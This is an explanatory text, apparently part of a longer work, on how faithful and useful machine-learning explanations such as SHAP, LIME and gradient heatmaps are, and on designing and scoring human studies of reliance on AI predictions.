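φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

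Most models cannot run with features missing, so v(S) has to be an average over possible values of the missing features. A common shortcut is to take those values from other cases as if all the features were independent. For a hospital model, this could pair an age of 90 with a pregnancy, and the model's output for that impossible patient would then affect the explanation for a real one. Using more realistic values gives different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that the model is still the same and only the meaning of a missing feature has changed.

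The pneumonia model has 46 features, which would mean evaluating about 70 trillion sets, so in general the values have to be approximated. One of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with the complexity penalty removed and different weights on the altered copies. LIME gives the most weight to copies close to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives a lot of weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of the features.

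### Gradient heatmaps

Many heatmaps for image networks start from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. The gradient can be close to zero for an important pixel if the output has already levelled off. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself, and multiplying each pixel's average by its difference from the baseline. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser heatmap. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network.

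### Two rules with the same explanation

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no inputs, fever (x₁) and rapid breathing (x₂), and outputs 1 to flag a patient as high-risk and 0 otherwise. The rule "x₁ AND x₂" flags patients with both signs, while "x₁ OR x₂" flags patients with at least one. The prediction to be explained is for a patient with both signs, and the baseline is a patient with neither.

| Rule | Fever added first | Fever added second | Shapley value of fever | Output without fever |
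|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ | Adds 0 | Adds 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₁ OR x₂ | Adds 1 | Adds 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

By symmetry, rapid breathing also gets 0.5 under both rules. Suppose the doctor then learns that the thermometer was broken and the patient has no fever. The model would no longer flag the patient under AND, but it still would under OR. The explanation "fever 0.5, rapid breathing 0.5" is correct for both rules, so she cannot tell from it whether the flag still stands.

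*Shapley Sets* (2023) has a similar example with the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where all three inputs are 1 in the prediction being explained and 0 on average. Each input gets the same Shapley value, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 2.

Whether LIME can distinguish AND from OR depends on how it weights the copies. If a copy's weight halves with each input switched off, each feature gets 2/3 under AND and 1/3 under OR. If all copies have equal weight, each feature gets 1/2 under either rule, as with SHAP. A reader therefore needs to know the weighting to interpret the numbers. Integrated Gradients results also depend on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* applies the method to x₁ × x₂, which is the same as AND for yes-or-no inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets 1/2, but with (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit. Both answers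 are valid because they compare the patient with different starting points.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate functions of its features, each weight depends only on that feature's function. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who uses such a method to infer how the output would respond to a change in a feature cannot, in general, do better than guess at random. A positive weight doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a weight of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores it. Bilodeau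 and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's result.

The theorem covers the worst case over every model of a given type, so explanations of a particular trained model may be more reliable. But Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets too. The result does not apply to simple models. For example, if the pneumonia model had no terms for pairs of features, asthma's SHAP weight would be the asthma term minus its average over all patients. That difference would be negative, so a doctor would correctly see that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

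They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out. The doctor with the broken thermometer would change the fever entry to "no" and look at the new output. This is the contrastive test from the discussion of error metrics, applied to a single patient.

### Randomising the model

A person can add up weights by hand for two inputs but not for a photograph, so researchers have looked for general tests of faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reset the weights of trained image networks to random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that depends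 on what a network has learned should change considerably in both tests.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but the heatmaps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, barely changed when the researchers randomised the network's weights. With Integrated Gradients, and with the gradient multiplied by the input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so parts of the photograph remain visible in the heatmap. Some of the heatmaps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. Someone judging by eye could easily mistake a random network's heatmap for a sensible explanation.

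Later work corrected parts of this. A heatmap can mark evidence for a label as positive and evidence against it as negative, but some of the original comparisons discarded the signs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite a demonstration that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves reported that the signed correlation fell to zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

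Binder and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the test gives heatmaps higher scores for changing. A heatmap of pure noise changes completely every time, so it can get an excellent score despite being useless. Randomising the upper layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the randomised network won't either, and a faithful heatmap should leave the grass blank both times. In one widely used type of network, shortcut connections carry signals past the randomised layer, and the outputs before and after randomisation were clearly correlated.

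They do not dispute that a good explanation should depend on the model's weights. A heatmap that stays the same however much of the network is randomised does not help show what the network learned. But a large change in the heatmap is not evidence of faithfulness, and the size of the change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Deleting the important features

A deletion test removes features in order of their attributed importance and measures how quickly the prediction changes. If the explanation identifies the features that matter, removing them first should change the prediction a lot. Binder and colleagues ran a version that replaced image patches with blurred ones. In their test, guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

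Deletion tests also have problems. Removing part of a photograph leaves an image unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the image is unfamiliar and not because the missing part mattered. Blurring that part instead reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Under the OR rule, deleting fever has no effect while rapid breathing remains, so a tester who stopped after one deletion would wrongly conclude that fever was irrelevant. Another version of the test avoids unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model without the supposedly important features, but it then tests a different model from the one that made the prediction. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that results vary with the way features are removed and with the predicted class, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results.

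A developer also cannot infer that explanations are faithful from other improvements in a model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares ways of training models to use the intended evidence instead of a shortcut. One method made the models more robust to changes in the shortcut and more reliant on the image foreground, but lowered the faithfulness score of their explanations.

### When explanations disagree

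Explanation methods often disagree, so running several and trusting whatever they agree on may not replace a test. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

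Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one explanation lists fever, age and cough, and another lists age, fever and blood pressure, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. Signed rank agreement also requires that each feature move the prediction in the same direction in both explanations.

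"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on models for four datasets. For a neural network trained to predict criminal defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both used patches of pixels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

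Some of this disagreement involves no error. LIME and SHAP can give different weights under the AND rule because they measure different things. Agreement can also be uninformative, since some methods are closely related. On the risk-score data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which is an average of gradients, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input. The result of a majority vote among the six methods would therefore depend partly on how many variants of each idea the developer had included. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would reduce confusion for users, but the methods could still agree on an unfaithful explanation.

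In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. The participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. People can manipulate some explanation methods to make a biased model look fair.

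### Does a more faithful explanation help people?

Baer and colleagues tested whether an explanation's faithfulness affects the person reading it. They simulated both the data and the AI, because with a real model they could not have known exactly how faithful an explanation was. They generated randomly varying curves of 200 points and added a peak or a valley 30 points long at a random place in each. The simulated AI assigned curves with an added peak to class A and those with an added valley to class B. The random part of each curve had bumps of about the same size, which made the added peak or valley hard to find by eye.

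A heatmap over the curve marked the stretch but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. One group of participants saw the heatmap in the right place. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. They added noise to make the heatmaps look realistic and kept their general appearance the same in all four groups.

The participants were 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. Each practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

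| Overlap with the true region | Average share predicted correctly | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Moving the heatmap by nine points out of 200, which gives the 70% overlap, brought people close to guessing. Moving it further made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, as the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. An explanation may be of little use once the overlap falls below some threshold above 70%. Baer and colleagues note that nobody knows where current methods fall on this scale.

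Of the 51 participants who saw fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, while many others did no better than chance, a split that the averages don't show. Nobody in the 70% or 55% group got more than 15 right. So lower faithfulness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some people in every group described only the coloured regions, without mentioning the curve underneath.

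The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the shifted ones were useless or misleading. Real heatmap methods may also make errors that look quite different from a sideways shift. Baer and colleagues cite earlier work by Colin and colleagues, who found no clear link between the faithfulness scores of real methods and how well people predicted the model's outputs. But those methods differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect. A more important limit for verification is that the simulated AI was always right, so participants had to predict its answers but never had to catch a mistake.

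### Can people tell by looking?

People may not recognise an unfaithful explanation, so they can't be relied on to ignore it. In the same experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of people in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group, although both groups were close to guessing when they predicted the AI. With fully correct heatmaps, people's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with how well they predicted the AI (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups the correlations were mostly near zero, so the ratings were least informative for people given bad explanations.

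*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a thought experiment in which the same explanation is attached to a second system that reaches its decisions differently. The explanation is just as convincing as before, but it is no longer faithful to how the system decides.

Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, studied what people's ratings of explanations depend on. They asked 200 online workers to rate, from 1 to 10, how well Grad-CAM heatmaps explained a network's recognition of cats and dogs. Ten other workers per picture had outlined the areas they thought best represented the animal. The ratings correlated more strongly with how closely the heatmaps matched these areas (0.428) than with how closely they matched the animal's full outline (0.268). No participant rated any heatmap below 3, even though some matched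 very poorly. LIME's blockier heatmaps got lower ratings than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and the match with the marked areas did not explain the difference.

These comparisons do not measure faithfulness. Mohseni and colleagues assumed that the heatmaps were faithful and compared them with what people expect a network to use. If a network recognised dogs by the grass around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the grass and score badly. They also found that participants paid less attention when a heatmap wrongly included background than when it left out part of the animal. Someone checking for a shortcut needs to pay more attention to the background, because highlighted grass may be the only visible sign that the network is not relying on the dog.

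## How is a human test of explanations designed and scored?

Experiments on explanations give people widely different tasks, and an explanation that helps with one task may not help with another. Baer and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's answers, and Mohseni and colleagues asked people to rate heatmaps. Neither task required deciding whether a prediction was right.

### Three levels of evaluation

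Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels.

In application-grounded evaluation, a system's intended users do the task it was built for, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure how well they do it. Experts may do a shortened version to save time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend using explanations written by people as a baseline.

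Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, so that lay people can take part. It includes tasks such as these:

- Binary forced choice: a person sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- Forward simulation: a person sees an input and an explanation, and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is true.
- Counterfactual simulation: a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

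Both simulation tasks measure whether a person understands the model, so a doctor could do well at them without objecting to the pneumonia model. She might correctly predict that it will rate an asthmatic as low-risk and that deleting the asthma from the record would raise the predicted risk. Doshi-Velez and Kim intended this, since they wanted to measure an explanation's quality regardless of whether the prediction was correct.

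In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property of an explanation, such as how few features it uses, without involving people. The deletion and randomisation tests of heatmaps are examples. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, this level suits types of explanation that have already proved useful to people, methods that are not yet mature, and cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. They left open which formal properties and which simplified tasks predict success in real use.

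### When the simple task gives the wrong answer

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results from forward simulation carry over to real decisions. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients. The AI judged 18 plates correctly. For half the plates, it explained its judgement by showing four similar plates with known fat content. For the other half, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. An explanation could reveal a mistake, e.g. by listing avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

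In the forward simulation experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar plates.

In the decision experiment, people judged the fat content themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. A developer who relied on forward simulation would therefore have seen no difference in performance, and one who asked the decision-makers what they preferred would have chosen the explanation that left more of the AI's errors uncorrected.

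Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results. They suggest that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. In a further study, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simulation experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. This result is only suggestive because the sample was small and mostly graduate students.

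These results are a good reason not to use forward simulation as a stand-in for prediction-level checks. They are less informative about model-level checks, where an auditor has time to study the model and wants to know how it will behave. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly list the auditor's actual understanding of the system among the most important measures for an audit. They consider reliance and the joint performance of person and model irrelevant to an audit.

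Ratings have been unreliable in other experiments too. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's reported reliance on an AI correlated only moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation.

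### Requirements for a realistic test

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) name four things a test needs before anyone can claim that an explanation method is useful in practice. The task must be real, and researchers must score it against the organisation's actual goals. The data must be as messy as they are in use. The users must have the expertise to understand the explanations. The test also needs "a robust inference strategy", which covers the sample size, hypotheses, conditions compared and statistical analysis.

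The food experiment doesn't meet this standard because the researchers simulated the AI and designed its explanations themselves. Most experiments fail to meet it in some way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Twenty used novices, and seven used a simulated AI.

Many papers on explanations report no test on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 included a test of their method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

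The true share is probably higher, because the search did not include the phrase "user study" and nobody checked the other 18,000 papers for experiments. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched more broadly and found 82 user studies in healthcare alone, even after excluding those with a simulated AI or unsuitable participants. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. They point out that even if their own search had missed nine tenths of the experiments, the share would be only 7%.

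The experiments were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones.

### The scores

Suppose a model makes a number of yes-or-no predictions and a person accepts or rejects each one. Rejecting a prediction means giving the opposite answer. The main scores are then:

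Decision accuracy = (right predictions accepted + wrong predictions rejected) / all predictions

Overreliance = wrong predictions accepted / all wrong predictions

Underreliance = right predictions rejected / all right predictions

The share of errors that people detect is 1 minus overreliance. Complementary performance means that

accuracy of person with model > the higher of (accuracy of person alone, accuracy of model alone)

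An invented example shows how these scores can conflict. Of 100 predictions, 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 4 = 82 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Overreliance | 60% | 80% |
| Errors detected | 40% | 20% |

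The explanations improved decision accuracy. The result also counts as complementary performance if people working alone score below 82%, because the model alone scores 80%. But people caught only half as many of the model's errors as before. The explanations made them accept ten more predictions, six right and four wrong, and accuracy rose because far more of the model's predictions were right than wrong.

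The verdict therefore depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include. If e is the share of wrong predictions and people accept right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, accuracy is

0.9(1 − e) + 0.4e without explanations, and 0.975(1 − e) + 0.2e with them.

With equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, accuracy falls from 65% to about 59%. The two formulas give the same result when e is about 27%, so explanations seem to help below that share and to harm above it. (In practice, people who met more errors would probably become more suspicious, so the rates would not stay exactly the same.)

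Whether explanations help can also depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Without explanations, people make 8 wrong rejections and 12 wrong acceptances. With explanations, they make 2 wrong rejections and 16 wrong acceptances. If a wrong acceptance is more than one and a half times as serious as a wrong rejection, the explanations do harm even on the original 100 cases.

Amarasinghe and colleagues addressed both problems when they redesigned an earlier experiment on detecting fraud in online purchases. The earlier researchers had adjusted the data so that half the transactions were fraudulent, and scored the analysts mainly by accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real fraud rate of 15% among the transactions that analysts review. They also replaced accuracy with the share of revenue lost through wrong decisions, since a missed fraud usually costs the merchant more than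 a blocked sale. Unlike the earlier researchers, they found no benefit from the explanations. Because they changed several other things too, nobody can say which change explains the different result.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment, reports a milder version of the pattern in the invented example. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

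One way to separate these effects is to calculate what accuracy was possible given how many predictions people accepted. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who accept two thirds of its predictions. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which predictions they accept. In the invented example, people without explanations accepted 84 predictions and could have got up to 96 decisions right. With explanations they accepted 94 and could have got at most 86 right, by rejecting six wrong predictions.

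*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits people's losses in a similar way. One part comes from relying on the model too much or too little overall, and the other from failing to tell which predictions to rely on. It compares people with a rational person who has the same information, since nobody could know in advance exactly which predictions are wrong.

### Did the model change the person's mind?

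When a person accepts a wrong prediction, the model may have misled her, or she may have been going to make the same mistake anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers ask for a decision before showing the prediction, then let the person revise it. Twenty of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this in at least one experiment. It allows two further scores, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as formulas. Both count only cases in which the person first disagreed with the model:

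Relative AI reliance = switches to a right prediction / all cases where the person was first wrong and the model right

Relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to a wrong prediction / all cases where the person was first right and the model wrong

In the condition without explanations, the person accepted 12 of the 20 wrong predictions. Suppose she had already given the same wrong answer by herself in seven of those 12 cases. In the other 13 of the 20 cases, she started with the right answer, kept it eight times and gave it up five times. Her relative self-reliance is 8/13, or 62%. The ordinary score puts her overreliance at 60%, but she gave up a right answer in only 38% of the cases where she started with one.

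The ordinary score is the better measure of how many errors a person misses, whatever the cause. The two-step procedure also affects the performance it measures. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the model's answer. A hospital whose doctors see the prediction first should not expect the same results.

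### What should the comparison be?

An explanation normally comes with a prediction, so a comparison with people who had no help mostly measures the effect of the prediction. In the decision experiment with plates of food, people working alone were right 46% of the time. Those who saw only the AI's answer were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation, 74%. A study without the middle group would have credited the explanations with a gain of 28 points, when 22 of them came from the prediction. (The AI by itself was right 75% of the time, so on average the explanations did not produce complementary performance either.)

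Lundberg and colleagues ran an experiment that gave anaesthesiologists a model's risk scores with SHAP explanations during surgery. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize it for having no group that saw only the scores. The experiment therefore gave good evidence for the system as a whole but none for the explanations.

Ideally, the comparison group also sees the model's confidence. An explanation may help only because it looks weak or confused when the model's confidence is low, in which case a single number would convey the same information faster. Confidence scores may not help either. Raees and Papangelis list one study in which showing the AI's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance. But if explanations don't help more than confidence scores, a developer has little reason to add them for this purpose.

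Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo conditions to the fraud experiment. Explanations in one listed features drawn at random, and those in the other listed features that could not matter, such as the seconds in the transaction's time stamp or the last two digits of the internet address. If people do as well with placebo explanations as with real ones, any benefit of the real ones does not come from their content.

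When the same people see every condition, the order can also bias the comparison. The fraud analysts saw SHAP explanations before the other kinds and the placebos last. The researchers suspect that the analysts had by then learned to ignore explanations, which would make the placebos look better than they were. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of the two kinds of explanation between participants. They also placed the AI's errors at the same positions for everyone, so that no one lost trust in it earlier because they saw an error sooner.

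### Sample size and preregistration

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. That may be too few to measure error detection, because only judgements of wrong predictions provide evidence about it, and wrong predictions are usually a minority. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop in the error detection rate from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 80 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. For a drop from 40% to 30%, they need about 360. If the model is right 80% of the time, getting those 360 takes about 1,800 judgements per group.

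These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. In the food experiment, the degrees of freedom show that the test of the difference between 68% and 74% treated 2,016 answers as independent. Those answers came from 84 people, only 19 of whom were in the group without explanations, so the reported p-value of 0.02 overstates the evidence for that difference. The fraud experiment had 500 transactions in each condition but only three analysts, so the researchers could not separate the effect of an explanation from differences in experience.

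Researchers can easily measure error detection more precisely by including more wrong predictions. If they do, they should report overreliance and underreliance separately, or recalculate accuracy for the error rate expected in use, as in the formulas above.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the main score before collecting data. It matters here because researchers have many scores to choose from. With the results in the invented example, they could truthfully report that explanations improved accuracy and reduced underreliance, and leave out the rest. Even if explanations had no effect, testing ten independent scores at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Researchers can also choose whom to exclude. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of 200 people from one experiment and 11 of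 113 from the other for wrong answers to questions such as what colour the sky is. This rule is sensible if researchers choose it before seeing how it affects the results.

### Pay and feedback

A participant paid a flat rate can finish fastest by accepting every prediction. If the model is right 80% of the time, that participant would make 80 correct decisions out of 100, the same number as people in the invented example who checked predictions without explanations. Raees and Papangelis report that people rely less blindly on an AI when being right matters more to them, for example when a mistake would mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss.

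*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers that recruited online workers to study decision-making with AI. Of the 88 that described what the pay consisted of, 47 offered a basic payment and a bonus, and most of the others mentioned only a basic payment. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. A bonus for accuracy rewards effort, but it treats missed fraud and false alarms as equally bad. If missed fraud does more harm, the bonus should give it more weight.

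Outcome feedback tells participants whether the prediction, or their own decision, was right. Without it, they have little chance to learn how often the model fails or what its explanations look like when it does. The fraud analysts received no such feedback during the experiment, and told the researchers that in their normal work they get regular reviews of their performance and particular mistakes. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest giving people a training period and a review with each kind of explanation, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

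Feedback is only as good as the recorded outcomes, however, and in the pneumonia data these would have seemed to confirm the asthma pattern.

### Efforts at standards

Stumpf and colleagues describe a 2025 seminar at which Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications, many with overlapping names. The participants drafted shared definitions, stating for each property whether researchers should measure it on the model or on people, and whether the measure is objective. They distinguished what people believe they understand from what they actually understand, and trust from reliance. They also recommended checking that an explanation is faithful before testing it on users. They left open how to measure joint performance because that depends on the task.

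Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues offer guidelines for choosing evaluation measures in healthcare based on the system and its users. Kaur and colleagues provide a template for reporting how a study paid its participants, along with a public collection of payment schemes.

Researchers still don't agree on how to score reliance. Raees and Papangelis show that when a person and a model start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, one common scheme counts this as overreliance and another leaves it out. Replications would show how much such choices matter. At the seminar, Nava Tintarev described a series of them on systems that make recommendations to groups, and noted that the field has few others.

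## Can people recognise a flawed model from its explanations?

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they ran two experiments to see whether people could use its explanations to recognise a bad model. In both, participants had to judge the model as a whole, and the results were encouraging. Other researchers have since run experiments with control groups, less obvious faults, and participants who did not know what to look for.

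### Choosing between two text classifiers

One experiment used the classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" partly by words in the message headers. The word "Posting", for instance, appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism group. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second classifier after removing many such words from the data by hand. They then collected 819 web pages for each category to test how well the two classifiers worked outside the newsgroups.

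| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would label half of the web pages correctly, so the original classifier had learned little that helped on them. A developer who looked only at held-out accuracy would still have chosen it.

The participants were online workers who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. Each worker saw six posts, with up to six words that had influenced each classifier shown side by side, and picked the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The researchers chose the posts either at random or with a procedure called submodular pick. Each of the four combinations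 had 100 workers. Most workers in each group chose the cleaned classifier, and the share was highest with LIME and submodular pick.

Submodular pick addresses a practical problem, which is that nobody has time to read an explanation for every post. It gives each word j an importance score

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight of word j in the explanation for post i. It then repeatedly adds the post whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered, so that the reader doesn't see the same words six times. A word with the same weight in 100 posts scores ten times as much as a word that matters in only one. The procedure is therefore good at showing widespread faults, but it may never show a rare one.

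Every worker in this experiment saw explanations. Without a group that saw only the posts and the predictions, we can't tell how many workers would have chosen correctly without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and did not notice the data's serious problems. This suggests the explanations helped, but the two studies used different procedures.

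The fault was also easy to recognise. "Posting" and "Host" look out of place in an argument about religion, and the workers had a cleaned classifier for comparison. A developer normally has no cleaned version, because making one requires knowing about the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated the choice between two classifiers, with a simulated user who recognised every misleading feature as soon as an explanation listed it.

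The researchers themselves used an error metric to establish which classifier was better. A developer could do the same with far fewer than their 1,638 web pages. With 200 labelled pages, the cleaned classifier would score better about 99% of the time. The experiment therefore supports using explanations mainly where a developer cannot get labelled cases from the setting where people will use the model.

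### Snow behind the wolves

In the other experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled 60 other photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs and answered the same questions.

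| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Before they saw any explanation, 17 students distrusted the classifier and 12 had thought of the snow, though they had other guesses too. The classifier's two mistakes were good clues. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. But a second look alone is unlikely to have raised the number who mentioned snow from 12 to 25.

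The result for trust is harder to interpret. The students never judged a sound classifier, so someone who distrusted every classifier would have given the right answer.

### Repeating the test with control groups

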